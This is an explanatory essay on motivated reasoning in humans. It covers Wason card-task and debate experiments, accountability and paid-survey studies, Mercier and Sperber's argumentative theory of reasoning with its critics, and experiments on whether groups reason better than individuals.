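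In their first experiment, 44 Cornell students answered 24 questions about their emotions, which sorted them clearly into people of high or low "emotional lability". The experimenter then told some students that scientists suspected a link between low lability and early death, and told others that the link was with high lability. The students had to test the rule that, in a group of monks and rabbis, everyone of the type linked to early death had died early. Each of four cards gave one fact about one man, which was low lability, high lability, early death or late death, and the students had to choose two cards. Among students whose own type was linked to early death, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. Nearly everyone picked the card for the type linked to early death, so the difference was whether they also picked the card for late death.

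The 46% success rate is less impressive than it looks because the students were told to choose exactly two cards. A student who picks the obvious card and guesses the other will be right one time in three. At that rate, about eight of the 24 threatened students would have succeeded, and eleven did. The result for the other students, two successes out of 20, is if anything more striking, because it suggests that something drew them to the wrong card.

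In the second experiment, people could choose as many cards as they liked, as in Wason's original. Eighty students tested stereotypes that members of the stereotyped groups had supplied, in the form "All women are bad drivers" or "All Asian Americans are smart". Of the students testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% found the right cards, compared with 16% for negative stereotypes about other groups, 14% for positive stereotypes about their own group and 20% for positive stereotypes about other groups.

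Wanting the rule to be false is the natural explanation, but prior belief is hard to exclude here as well. A woman who drives well is an exception to the rule about women drivers, so she has good reason to think the rule is false and probably knows what an exception would look like. Earlier researchers had found that people do better on the task when they suspect the rule is false, whatever they want. Dawson and colleagues point out that members of a group should know its positive stereotypes, and exceptions to them, just as well. That is a fair reply, but only 14 students tested a positive stereotype about their own group. The first experiment is less open to this objection because students had no prior knowledge of emotional lability among monks, but they may well have expected to live a long time.

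So people reason better about conclusions they dislike than about other conclusions of equal difficulty. Dawson and colleagues doubt that the threatened students' improvement would carry over to a later puzzle about letters and numbers, because the students were probably thinking "this can't be right" rather than "I should look for a counterexample". In other work, they found that people will accept an unwelcome claim once they have examined good evidence for it.

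Wishes may not always affect reasoning so simply. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* used a version of the task with claims like those of television pundits, such as that the incumbent always wins when unemployment drops. People did the task just before or just after the 2012 US presidential election. Their reasoning depended jointly on their ideology, which candidate the claim favoured, and whether the result was already known.

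### Truth as the assigned goal

Schwardmann and colleagues also tested whether debaters would pursue accuracy as readily as they took up an assigned side. At the online competitions, they offered a prize of either 5 or 50 euros for an accurate answer. The gap between the sides on factual questions was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence in one's own side fell from about 9 points to about 5 with the larger prize, but the difference was not statistically significant. On each 50-euro question, the average debater's expected winnings were about 2 euros lower than those of the adjudicators, who had no side to argue.

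The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied another way of encouraging accuracy, by telling people they would have to justify their judgements to someone. In a 1983 experiment, he asked people for their thoughts on controversial political issues. Those who knew the listener's views shifted their own towards them, while those who did not know them thought in more complex ways, weighing considerations on both sides. Having to justify their views therefore made people think more fairly only when they could not work out which answer would please the listener.

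In another 1983 experiment, Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case in varying orders, and they gave too much weight to whatever came first. Expecting to justify their verdict removed this bias if they knew they would have to before reading the evidence, but not if they were told afterwards. The lawsuit experiment showed a similar pattern when people were given a side rather than a reason to be accurate, so both kinds of goal seem to affect people mostly while they are taking in information. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found that people who committed themselves to a position before learning that they would have to defend it put their effort into justifying it.

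Trying harder can also make a judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) had people predict a student's grades from a useful fact, how many hours he studied each week, with or without irrelevant details about him. By Bayes' rule, an irrelevant detail should change nothing, because it is equally probable for a good student and a poor one, so its term in the sum of logarithms is $\log 1 = 0$. But people let such details dilute the useful fact and predicted grades closer to the average, especially when they expected to justify their predictions. They were conscientiously using more of the information, but did not know that some of it was worthless.

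Trying to be accurate improves a judgement only if the person has a good idea of how to be accurate. In their review, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability produces careful and self-critical thinking under rather narrow conditions. It does so chiefly when people know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement, and when they don't know that audience's views.

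Political scientists have tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces partisan disagreement about facts. Surveys in the United States regularly find that supporters of the president's party think the economy is doing better than its opponents do. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) offered some respondents payment for correct answers and asked others on screen to answer as accurately as they could. Both treatments reduced the partisan gap. Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap on factual questions by more than half, and that paying people something for admitting they did not know cut it by about 80%.

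Payment may have made people reason better. Both research teams instead favoured the explanation that many partisans had been cheering for their party and either did not believe their own answers or had no real belief at all. If they are right, ordinary surveys exaggerate how much people's wishes distort their beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy partly for this reason, and the debaters' gap remained.

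Later studies found that payment has a smaller effect. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid for correct answers and let people look for information before they answered. Cheering inflated the partisan gap only modestly, and payment had no effect on which sources people consulted. Rathje and colleagues (2023) found that paying Americans to judge correctly whether political headlines were true reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more likely to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. Paying people to identify headlines that their political allies would like made their judgements of truth less accurate.

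### Holding two goals at once

These results support neutrality of aim fairly well. People took up a random side within minutes, even when it went against their politics, and nothing suggests that they struggled to want what the experimenter asked them to want. Their other values mostly stayed the same. Schwardmann and colleagues had debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Before the debate, the assigned side had almost no effect on the division (a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale), and afterwards the difference was about a fifth of a step. In the notation of the first section, adopting a new $u$ for the length of a debate changed $p$ more clearly than it changed the rest of what people cared about.

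Preparing a case for an assigned side moderately biases people's beliefs toward that side. In principle, someone could prepare the motorcyclist's case and then predict the judge's award from the whole file, keeping the two tasks separate. People instead seem to base their prediction on whatever they gathered for the case. This is why paying them for an accurate prediction at the end does so little to reduce the bias, while making them search for the other side's arguments reduces it a lot.

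The evidence for neutrality of skill is thinner, since few researchers have graded how well people argue for sides they accept and sides they reject. Debaters could usually think of arguments against their own position, and these made up about 43% of the arguments they named before the debate. But judges gave higher scores to debaters who happened to believe more strongly in their assigned side. Those debaters may have known more about that side beforehand, or sincerity may make a speaker more convincing, which some theorists think is why people deceive themselves. The logic puzzle is cleaner evidence because the students who solved it and the students who failed were working on the same four cards.

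## What is reasoning for, according to the argumentative theory and its critics?

In Wason's card puzzle, students testing an unpleasant claim about their own group found the right cards far more often than the others. This is odd if reasoning exists to help each person find out what is true. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that it exists mainly to produce arguments that persuade other people and to judge other people's arguments. Someone who wants to defeat a claim looks for evidence against it, and these students did that well.

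Psychologists had long studied how people reason but had said little about why. According to Mercier (2011), in *The Argumentative Theory*, Sperber arrived at the theory while assessing the state of psychology. Researchers kept collecting evidence that people reason badly but did not question the assumption that reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions.

### Inference and reasoning

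Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" only for cases where a person has in mind the reasons for a conclusion as well as the conclusion. They call any process that produces a new belief, expectation or plan from what the mind already contains an inference, and they think all such processes are unconscious. Mercier gives the example of a person about to cross a street who sees a car coming fast and stops. She doesn't consider reasons for stopping, just as she doesn't consider reasons for taking her usual cereal from the supermarket shelf. But if she has to buy chocolate spread for the first time, she may reason about it, comparing prices and calories and considering which jar each gives her a reason to choose.

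Many psychologists explain this difference with two systems, a fast one that produces intuitions and a slow one that reasons and can correct them. Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning itself depends on a kind of intuition, because someone has to see that an argument's premises support its conclusion. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Most people believe that they exist without wanting a reason for it, but anyone who looks for one will probably find this argument convincing at once. Philosophers still disagree about why the argument is a good one, but people accept it because the step from premise to conclusion seems obvious to them.

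Mercier and Sperber therefore propose that people have a mechanism that takes in a possible reason and a conclusion and produces an intuition about how strongly the reason supports the conclusion. They compare it to the mechanisms that let people sense what someone else is thinking or what a speaker means, which also deal with thoughts and words and not directly with the things these are about. People build long arguments consciously, but each step relies on an intuition whose workings they cannot observe.

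The reasoning mechanism is very specialised, since it deals only with how premises relate to conclusions. But premises and conclusions can be about taxes, bridges or a friend's honesty, so people can use it to reason about any subject. Mercier and Sperber call this "virtual domain generality". A kitchen scale is similar, because it measures only weight but can weigh anything that fits on it. So people's ability to reason about any subject doesn't show that they have an all-purpose reasoning engine, or that they reason equally well for every purpose. The mechanism might still suit some uses, such as persuading people, better than others.

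### Why a speaker would offer reasons

Mercier and Sperber use "function" to mean an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions, and its main function is the one it is best adapted to. For example, people can run and walk on their feet, but the flat-footed human posture suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is the main function of feet. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can help someone thinking alone, and claim only that it is better adapted to argument.

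Mercier and Sperber find the usual accounts of reasoning's function unconvincing. Some psychologists think that reasoning evolved to correct mistaken intuitions, but it also introduces mistakes, and people who reason about an intuition tend to find justifications for it. Others think that it evolved to help people deal with new situations and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber reply that this describes learning in general and does not explain why people use reasons.

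Their own account starts from communication, which can last only if both speakers and listeners benefit from it. A listener can learn things she could not easily have found out for herself, but a speaker may gain by misleading her. Some signals cannot be faked. Only a strong deer can carry large antlers, and someone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking. But most of what people tell each other could be false, so listeners have to guard against being misled. Mercier and Sperber call this "epistemic vigilance".

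Listeners do it partly by judging whether the speaker is competent and means well. Even three-year-olds take some account of competence. Listeners also check whether the message fits what they already believe. If it doesn't, the safest response is to reject it, but a listener who always does this will often reject the truth.

Suppose a hunter tells her companion the herd has moved to the far valley, but he believes it is still by the river and doesn't trust her enough to take her word. She could try to show that she is an expert on herds, or she could point out that the fresh tracks lead away from the river, which he can see for himself. Once he accepts this, he will find it easier to agree with her than to keep believing the herd is by the river. She has changed his mind without needing his trust, and both may eat better as a result. Mercier imagines two of our ancestors who cannot reason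 and so are stuck as soon as they disagree.

Jean-Louis Dessalles, who studies the evolution of language, objected in a commentary published with the article that natural selection does not favour individuals for improving a group's knowledge. A speaker who corrects other people's beliefs seems to help them without benefiting. Mercier and Sperber replied that speakers argue for whatever they benefit from having others believe, true or not, while listeners benefit from picking out what is true. Everyone plays both roles. As listeners became better at checking whether messages made sense, speakers gained from showing that theirs did, and listeners then gained from judging arguments more carefully.

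Mercier and Sperber admit that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence that early humans argued, although anthropologists have often seen people arguing in small-scale societies. The theory therefore depends mostly on whether people today reason as it predicts. Mercier compares this to testing the idea that a hammer is for driving screws, which anyone would discard soon after trying it.

### One-sided speakers and fair listeners

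If reasoning is for arguing, we should expect people to be biased when they produce arguments and fairer when they judge other people's. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for reasons against her own claim, so she should mostly find reasons for it. Her listener wants to learn from her without being misled, so he should try to distinguish good arguments from bad ones. If he rejected every argument for a conclusion he did not already hold, he would learn nothing from her and she would have no reason to argue. Mercier and Sperber say the theory would make no evolutionary sense if listeners were wholly unable to judge arguments soundly.

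In 2011 Mercier and Sperber called the speaker's one-sidedness "confirmation bias", but they later preferred "myside bias". The later term is better because their theory predicts that people look for evidence for their own claims and against claims they oppose, rather than favouring confirmation in general.

One of their examples is another of Wason's puzzles. The experimenter has a rule for making sets of three numbers and says that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Participants suggest further sets, learn whether each one fits, and try to work out the rule. Many guess something like "even numbers in ascending order" and then test only sets that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The true rule is that the numbers increase, so these tests never show them that their guess is wrong. Fewer than one person in ten manages to disprove their own hypothesis, even when the experimenter tells them to try. But Cowley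 and Byrne (2005) found that more people tried to disprove a hypothesis, and gave it up much more readily, when it seemed to come from someone else.

Mercier and Sperber think people who test their own guesses in this way are mostly not reasoning at all, so they don't count it as biased reasoning. Someone who remembers putting his keys in his trousers sensibly looks there first, instead of checking that they are missing from his jacket. People show real myside bias when they look for reasons to support an answer they have already reached.

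Logic problems show a similar difference. Fewer than 10% of people can work out that "No C are B" and "All B are A" imply that some A are not C. People usually settle on the first conclusion that occurs to them and hardly look for a counterexample. They do much better when the conclusion is one they find absurd, such as "All fish are trout", because they then try to show that the premises lead to the opposite. The problems with absurd conclusions are no easier, and people don't spend longer on them. This counts against the standard explanation of myside bias, which is that people have too little working memory to consider alternatives.

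The theory also requires people to be good at judging arguments, and the evidence for this is more mixed. In an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1979), students read strong and weak arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam in the final year. One strong argument cited data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam, while a weak one was a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take these exams because graduate students did. Students whom the exam would affect found the strong arguments much more persuasive than the weak ones. This is encouraging for the theory, since people with something at stake paid attention to how good the arguments were.

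But the Stanford students in the death penalty experiment also had to evaluate evidence, and they evaluated it very one-sidedly. Mercier and Sperber explain that these students already had an opinion, so when they appeared to be evaluating the studies, they were mostly producing arguments for or against them. This is plausible, because people who dislike a conclusion spend longer on the argument and use most of that time to think of objections. But it also makes the theory harder to test. If researchers count every biased evaluation as production, they can never find biased evaluation. Mercier and Sperber admit that production and evaluation are hard to assess separately during a discussion.

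We should not expect even an ideal listener to ignore what she already believes. Epistemic vigilance consists partly in checking new claims against old beliefs, so a vigilant listener will be harder to convince of something she thinks improbable. Like the two readers who started with different opinions of claim X, she can doubt a claim without wanting it to be false. The theory therefore predicts that listeners with no side to defend will be fairly free of directional goals, but not that they will set aside their prior beliefs.

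It is also unclear what makes an argument strong. In another of the commentaries, the psychologist Mike Oaksford suggested that strength can mean how probable the premise makes the conclusion, or how much it changes the conclusion's odds. In one of his examples, 10% of the birds in a sanctuary are swans, half the swans are white, and 10% of all the birds are white. Anna argues that a bird is white because it is a swan. Swans are nine times as likely to be white as the other birds, so her premise changes the odds a lot, but it leaves the conclusion only 50% probable. Ben argues that the bird is not white because it is not a swan. This is a logical fallacy, since other birds can be white, but 94% of the birds that are not swans are not white. A listener who judged the arguments by logic alone would do worse than one who considered how common white birds are in each group, so poor results on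 logic problems don't show that people judge everyday arguments badly.

The philosopher Maralee Harrell objected that untrained students can usually pick out the conclusion of a simple argument but are poor at identifying its premises and how they support it. Mercier and Sperber replied that a person can speak a language fluently without knowing what a verb is. Their reply is a fair answer to Harrell's evidence about analysing arguments, but it is not direct evidence that people judge arguments well.

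### Reasoning ahead of an argument

People also reason when nobody is arguing with them. Mercier and Sperber think they are often preparing for later challenges, and that much motivated reasoning is preparation of this kind. On this account, when Ditto and Lopez's students looked for reasons to doubt an unwelcome saliva test, they were getting ready to answer others, and any effect on their own beliefs was indirect. People who cannot find a good defence of an opinion may become less attached to it. The theory also suggests that people try to satisfy Kunda's imagined dispassionate observer because real observers might ask for their reasons. Mercier and Sperber stress that people are rarely conscious of building a case in this way.

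In an experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno (2008), people had to divide two tasks, one short and fun and the other long and hard, between themselves and a stranger. They could choose who did which or let a computer assign the tasks at random. People who took the easy task judged this fairer than the people who received the hard one did. The difference disappeared when participants had to keep their minds on something else while judging, so people apparently needed to think in order to excuse themselves. This result fits the argumentative theory, but it fits equally well with the idea that people make excuses only to themselves.

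The theory also predicts that reasoning about a decision draws people towards the option that is easiest to justify. Simonson (1989) asked people to choose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. When he added a third beer that cost more than the second but was no better, more people chose the second. The third beer gave them an easy argument for the second. The effect was stronger among people who had to justify their choice.

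In another study, by Hsee (1999), people chose between a two-ounce chocolate in the shape of a cockroach, worth $2, and a half-ounce chocolate heart, worth 50 cents. Although more than half thought they would enjoy the heart more, 68% chose the cockroach. Mercier and Sperber think these people found disgust harder to defend than a difference in size and price. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran pointed out that a hungry ancestor with the same choice would have benefited from taking the larger one.

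Adults also often keep spending on a failing project because they have already spent so much, as the British and French governments did with Concorde. Arkes and Ayton (1999) noted that animals and young children seem much less prone to this mistake, and suggested that adults make it by misapplying the rule "do not waste". If reasoning served mainly to correct bad decisions, we would expect adults to do better.

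Mercier and Sperber concede that most of their predictions also follow from other theories. They think reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions tend to be easier to justify, so their theory can be tested only in cases where the easiest decision to justify is not the best one. They claim their theory has the advantage of explaining all these findings together, while other theories mostly just describe each bias.

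### Justifying oneself

In their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber proposed a further social function for reasoning, which is to justify oneself. On their account, people need to know what to expect of each other, and they rely on shared norms and on guesses about what others are thinking. Reasons connect the two, because someone who gives a reason for what he did presents his motive as a proper one, and so tells other people which norms he accepts. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci quotes and criticises this part of the book in *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020).

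Suppose a guest leaves a party early and says he has to work in the morning. He is telling the host that he thinks a guest should have a good reason to leave and that he isn't simply bored, though he may be. Mercier and Sperber accept that the reasons people give are often not what moved them. They write that the main role of reasons is "to explain and justify after the fact" the conclusions people have reached. Hume thought that reason works out how to satisfy a passion, whereas in Mercier and Sperber's account, people do much of their reasoning after they have decided.

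Dogramaci says he cannot see how this could be an evolutionary function. If the reasons people give are often not their real motives, it is unclear how hearing those reasons helps anyone decide whom to trust. He adds that saying people give reasons to manage their reputations explains as little as saying they sleep to rest. We would still need to know how managing a reputation by giving false reasons helped anyone survive or reproduce.

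Mercier and Sperber's remark that people use reasons to express commitments suggests an answer. The guest's excuse may be false, but the host can hold him to it. If he leaves the next party just as early with no work the next day, he will look inconsistent. A false reason can therefore be a fairly good guide to future behaviour if other people remember it and mind when he acts against it. The theory would then predict that people take more care over their excuses with neighbours than with strangers they will never meet again.

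### Does it pay to share one's beliefs?

Dogramaci's main objection is to the argumentative theory itself. Mercier and Sperber claim that myside bias helps speakers persuade listeners. Dogramaci doubts that this is generally an advantage, because the bias helps a speaker convince others of what she already believes, rather than of whatever would benefit her. For example, if she tells people where she thinks the best food is, they may help her gather it, but they may also eat it before she does.

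He considers what evidence the two people might have.

- **They have the same evidence and disagree.** The speaker is as likely as the listener to be the one who has misjudged it, so she gains nothing on average by pushing her view.
- **She has more evidence and knows it.** Then she can simply share the evidence, and needs no bias to do so.
- **She has more evidence but does not know it.** Arguing for her view may bring this out, but the same habit would make her argue just as hard when her evidence was worse.

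After reading a draft, Mercier suggested that when two people disagree, it is best for each to start by assuming they are right and let their listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci asked why this would work better than both people becoming less confident as soon as they found that they disagreed.

Part of the answer may be that people often want others to share their beliefs because they have to act together. A hunter who believes the herd is in the far valley wants to go there, and wants company. Mercier and Sperber make a related point in their reply to Dessalles, that speakers and listeners who are coordinating an action often both benefit from sharing true information. But Dogramaci's examples of rivalry are realistic too, and nobody knows how often our ancestors were in each situation. His objection does show that a bias towards what people want others to believe would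 be more useful than a bias towards whatever they happen to believe. The debaters who quickly came to believe the side they had drawn at random suggest that people may have this more useful bias.

Mercier and Sperber also defend myside bias as a way of dividing work. In an example from their book that Dogramaci quotes, two engineers, Ella and Dick, have to choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. Each could study the pros and cons of both. But if Ella, who prefers the suspension bridge, looks only for reasons for it and against the cantilever, and Dick does the opposite, each has to find half as many arguments. They can then debate and judge each other's arguments, which is easier than finding them.

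Dogramaci replies that few everyday choices are as hard as designing a bridge, and that the important reasons are seldom hard to find. People who miss them, as in Wason's card puzzle, usually do so because of myside bias. He thinks the defence may work for some unusual tasks. Two mathematicians may collect more useful results if one spends her life trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and the other spends his trying to refute it than if each works on both. But he doubts that ordinary reasoning is much like this.

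Ella and Dick could also have divided the work by tossing a coin, without either having a bias. With myside bias, they don't have to agree on a division, and Mercier and Sperber note that people often know most about the option they favour, so each engineer probably gets the half they know more about. But the bias divides the work only if they disagree. If both had preferred the suspension bridge, neither would have looked for its faults, and they would have become more confident without learning much.

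The philosopher Drew Khlentzos and the psychologist Bruce Stevenson raised a different problem in their commentary. A speaker who wants to win an argument should anticipate objections to her view, so a one-sided search for arguments is a fault even in an arguer. Mercier and Sperber think people don't anticipate objections because it is easier to offer the first decent argument that occurs to them and let the other person find the flaws. This makes sense in a conversation, where a speaker can try again, but less sense for someone who has only one chance, such as the writer of a letter.

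### Reasoning for one's own benefit

Jonathan Evans, a psychologist who helped develop the two-systems theory, accepted in his commentary that reasoning might have evolved for argument. He thought that people had since come to use it for reflection and planning, just as other traits can acquire new purposes. People can learn from experience to repeat what has worked, but this doesn't help with events that have never happened. He pointed out that politicians have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they foresaw the consequences, and that no other animal could do this. Evans also noted that people with higher general intelligence do better on novel problems.

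Mercier and Sperber replied that imagining the future, simulating it and planning for it may be separate abilities that do not involve reasons in their sense. This avoids the objection, but it also narrows the theory. On this view, a shopper who finds an open slot in her calendar and then a store near where she will be may not be reasoning. The theory would explain little about how people plan, and its predictions of bias would apply only once she started giving reasons. Evans's politicians are a less clear case, because they surely considered reasons against using the weapons, though probably in discussion with advisers.

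Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran proposed a view between the two, drawing on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. On this view, reasoning is a conversation that people have learned to hold with themselves, but its function is to help them work out what to think. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran also found a tension in the argumentative theory. If reasoning were for persuasion, discussion should make people better at defending what they already believe, but Mercier and Sperber emphasise how often people in groups change their minds and reach the truth.

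Mercier and Sperber said that this misread them, because they think reasoning also evolved for listeners, who benefit from changing their minds when they hear good reasons. They also asked why a tool for private thought would take the form of a dialogue. Programmers who wrote software to reason did not usually design it to argue with itself, so if human reasoning has this form, that suggests it was originally for arguing with others. But Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran agree that reasoning comes from conversation and disagree only about what it is for now. Myside bias is better evidence against their view. As they acknowledge, someone who wants to reach the right conclusion has no good reason to prefer evidence that confirms her guess.

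The philosopher Keith Frankish suggested that people thinking alone might collect arguments for their own views because they value having settled opinions and plans, and don't want to be tempted to change their minds later. In effect, they would be arguing with their future selves. Mercier and Sperber replied that if people's resolve had been too weak, natural selection would probably have strengthened it directly. This reply is not decisive, because evolution often adapts existing traits, and reasoning might already have been available to strengthen resolve.

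There is some evidence that people reason differently when the audience is themselves. In an experiment by Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb on choices like the one between the beers, people who had to justify their choice to others were more influenced by the useless third option, while people prompted to think about regretting a poorly made decision were not influenced by it. Mercier and Sperber replied that avoiding regret is not reasoning as they define it. But people who ask themselves whether a choice is justified seem to be considering reasons, and in this experiment they did so better than people preparing to answer to others. The result supports Mercier and Sperber's claim that having an audience draws people towards what is easy to defend, but it counts somewhat against the idea that private reasoning is always preparation for an audience.

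Dogramaci adds that good solitary reasoning would surely have been useful to hunter-gatherers, so it is strange that humans did not evolve to do it better. He contrasts this with human eyes, which detect only a narrow range of light because eyes first evolved in water, which blocks most other wavelengths, and evolution did not start again when animals moved onto land. There is no similar story in which humans once lived in a wholly social environment and then left it. Mercier and Sperber can reply that they never claimed reasoning was useless to individuals, just as feet are not useless for running. But they still need to explain why the benefits of persuading others outweighed the harm from a bias that misleads people when they reason alone.

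### Rival social accounts

Other theorists agree that reasoning or its biases evolved for social life but disagree about what people gain. Dessalles thinks people argue to show off. In his view, spotting an inconsistency advertises a person's ability to detect lies and errors, and resolving one shows that she can defend herself. He thinks this explains why people talk so much about trivial matters, and he observed that academics who write commentaries would be less keen if they could not sign them. Mercier and Sperber answered that people trying to impress would look for the best argument, whereas most people use the first one that will do. They compared reasoning to a crow's drab but useful tail rather than a peacock's.

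In 2011, the same year as Mercier and Sperber's article, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who knows she is lying may give herself away, and lying takes mental effort. If she believes what she is saying, she shows no signs of lying and has less to keep track of, and others may punish her less if they find out it was false. On their theory, her reasoning is therefore biased towards whatever it would benefit her for others to believe. The theory avoids Dogramaci's objection, because her beliefs already follow her interests. Mercier and Sperber's theory does not require her to believe her own arguments, so on their account self-persuasion is more of a side effect.

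The philosopher Andy Norman argued in *Why We Reason* (2016) that people reason mainly to align their intentions. They give reasons to bring other people's beliefs and desires into line with their own so that they can cooperate, usually to everyone's benefit. On this account, the hunter wants her companion to agree with her because she needs him to come along. The account explains the usefulness of shared beliefs better than it explains myside bias. The two would be just as well aligned if she adopted his view, and bias helps only if she would rather follow her own plan than his.

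The philosopher Uwe Peters proposed in 2020 that confirmation bias helps people change the social world to match their beliefs. For example, a teacher who believes that a quiet pupil is gifted may notice the pupil's successes, overlook some failures, and give her harder work. The pupil may then become as good as the teacher believed, without the teacher having to argue with anyone. But this works only for beliefs about people and institutions that can respond, and not for beliefs about things like the weather.

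The philosopher Dan Williams argues that people's beliefs respond to social rewards and punishments, so they unconsciously tend towards beliefs that others will reward, even if the evidence is poor. Kahan's account of partisans who protect their standing among friends is similar. In a commentary on Mercier and Sperber, the psychologist David Pietraszewski made the related point that people sometimes agree or disagree to show whose side they are on, and then who is arguing should matter as much as what they say. Mercier and Sperber welcomed this observation, but thought it described how people use communication in general more than what reasoning is for.

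It is difficult to test these accounts by checking whether people are biased in private. Mercier and Sperber predict that real myside bias occurs only in argumentative situations, but they also say that bias found only during actual arguments would count against their theory. The two claims are compatible because they think people who reason alone are often anticipating an argument, so bias in private is no evidence against the theory. The table gives observations that would separate the accounts better, but these are predictions, not findings.

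| Account | What people gain | What we should observe |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative theory | Listeners accept their claims | People with no side to defend judge arguments on their merits |
| Display | A reputation for being clever | People look for impressive arguments even when a plain one would persuade |
| Self-deception | They mislead others without being caught | Sincere speakers are more persuasive than insincere ones with the same arguments, mainly when listeners can see them |
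| Aligning intentions | Others join their plans | Bias is stronger when people have to act together |
| Matching reality to beliefs | Other people come to fit their beliefs | Bias is stronger about people than about things that cannot respond |
| Social approval | Allies reward them for their beliefs | Beliefs change when allies' views change, even if nobody asks for reasons |

Tetlock's participants moved towards a listener's views when they knew what those views were. This fits the social approval account better than the argumentative theory, under which we would expect people to prepare a defence of what they already thought. But participants who had already committed themselves did defend their position, as Mercier and Sperber would predict. The debaters scored higher when they argued for sides they believed in, which is at least consistent with the self-deception account.

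Several of these accounts could be true together, since a trait can have more than one function. The argumentative theory depends more than most of the others on listeners who judge arguments well. If hardly anyone could tell a good argument from a bad one, people could still show off, deceive themselves or win their friends' approval, but there would be little point in giving good reasons.

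## Do people reason better in argument than alone?

If reasoning evolved for argument, people should reason better when someone challenges them than when they think alone, and they should be able to tell good arguments from bad ones when they listen. Psychologists have mostly tested these predictions with logic and arithmetic puzzles. These have right answers, so researchers can see whether discussion moves people towards the correct one or only towards agreement.

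### Groups and the card puzzle

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave Wason's card puzzle to college students, some working alone and others in groups of five or six. Of the individuals, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups did better because their members reasoned together, rather than because of imitation or peer pressure.

A group has an advantage even if its members are no help to each other, because it is more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it alone, the chance that at least one person in a group of five will solve it is

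$$1-(1-0.09)^5\approx 0.38$$

and in a group of six it is about 0.43. So if the groups had only recognised and adopted a solver's answer, we would expect about 40% of them to succeed. Some groups probably found an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller gain on the same puzzle, which 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved. Most people do not expect discussion to help this much, and neither do psychologists who study reasoning.

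In an interview with Prosocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber said that small groups usually adopt the best member's solution or put one together from pieces that different members have found. They think people in these groups still look for reasons in a biased and lazy way, but that the groups succeed because members judge each other's reasons more strictly than their own.

### Arguments or confidence?

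A group might instead follow whoever sounds most certain. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and seven of 12 did so when it was wrong.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the influence of arguments from that of confidence. They first gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After answering each problem, the student read a single reason that an earlier participant had given. The reasons were printed, so students could not hear a tone of voice, and they contained no phrases such as "it's obvious". Students changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they had the wrong answer and read a reason for the right one, and in none of the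 35 cases where they had the right answer and read a reason for the wrong one.

The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married.

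Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one, and 62 of them could then explain why it was right. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle gave up their answer. People who were very sure of the wrong answer changed their minds about as often as the rest. Those who thought most highly of their own reason changed their minds more often than the others (46% against 30%).

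The students in the death penalty experiment were much harder to persuade. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that the argument about Linda was simple enough for some people to understand before they started thinking of objections. This would fit Mercier and Sperber's claim that people who seem to evaluate evidence unfairly are really producing arguments against it. But Trouche, Sander and Mercier say researchers need to repeat the result with other arguments and beliefs.

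People might also have accepted an argument that merely looked logical. The researchers tested this by changing the question so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, then showing people the old argument for "yes". Only one person in 26 accepted it.

The researchers then studied real discussions. Ninety-eight Swiss university students tried the puzzle about Linda alone and then again in groups of three to five. In another experiment, 151 French children aged about ten did the same with arithmetic problems. The table separates groups in which someone had already solved the problem from groups in which nobody had.

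| Problem | Groups with a solver that gave the right answer | Groups without a solver that gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linda (students) | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Machines making widgets (children) | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
| Textbook arithmetic problem (children) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Stamp collector (children) | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

In four of the 11 student groups with a solver, the most confident member had got the problem wrong, and the solver still convinced the group. Among the children, the solver convinced the group in 11 of 12 such cases on the widget and textbook problems.

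The stamp problem was the exception. Knowing who was right predicted a group's answer no better than knowing who was confident. The researchers adapted the problem from a well-known puzzle in which a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He has made $20, since he paid $140 and received $160. But someone can plausibly argue that he lost $10 when he bought the horse back for more than he had sold it for. Perhaps a good argument wins less reliably when there is also a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

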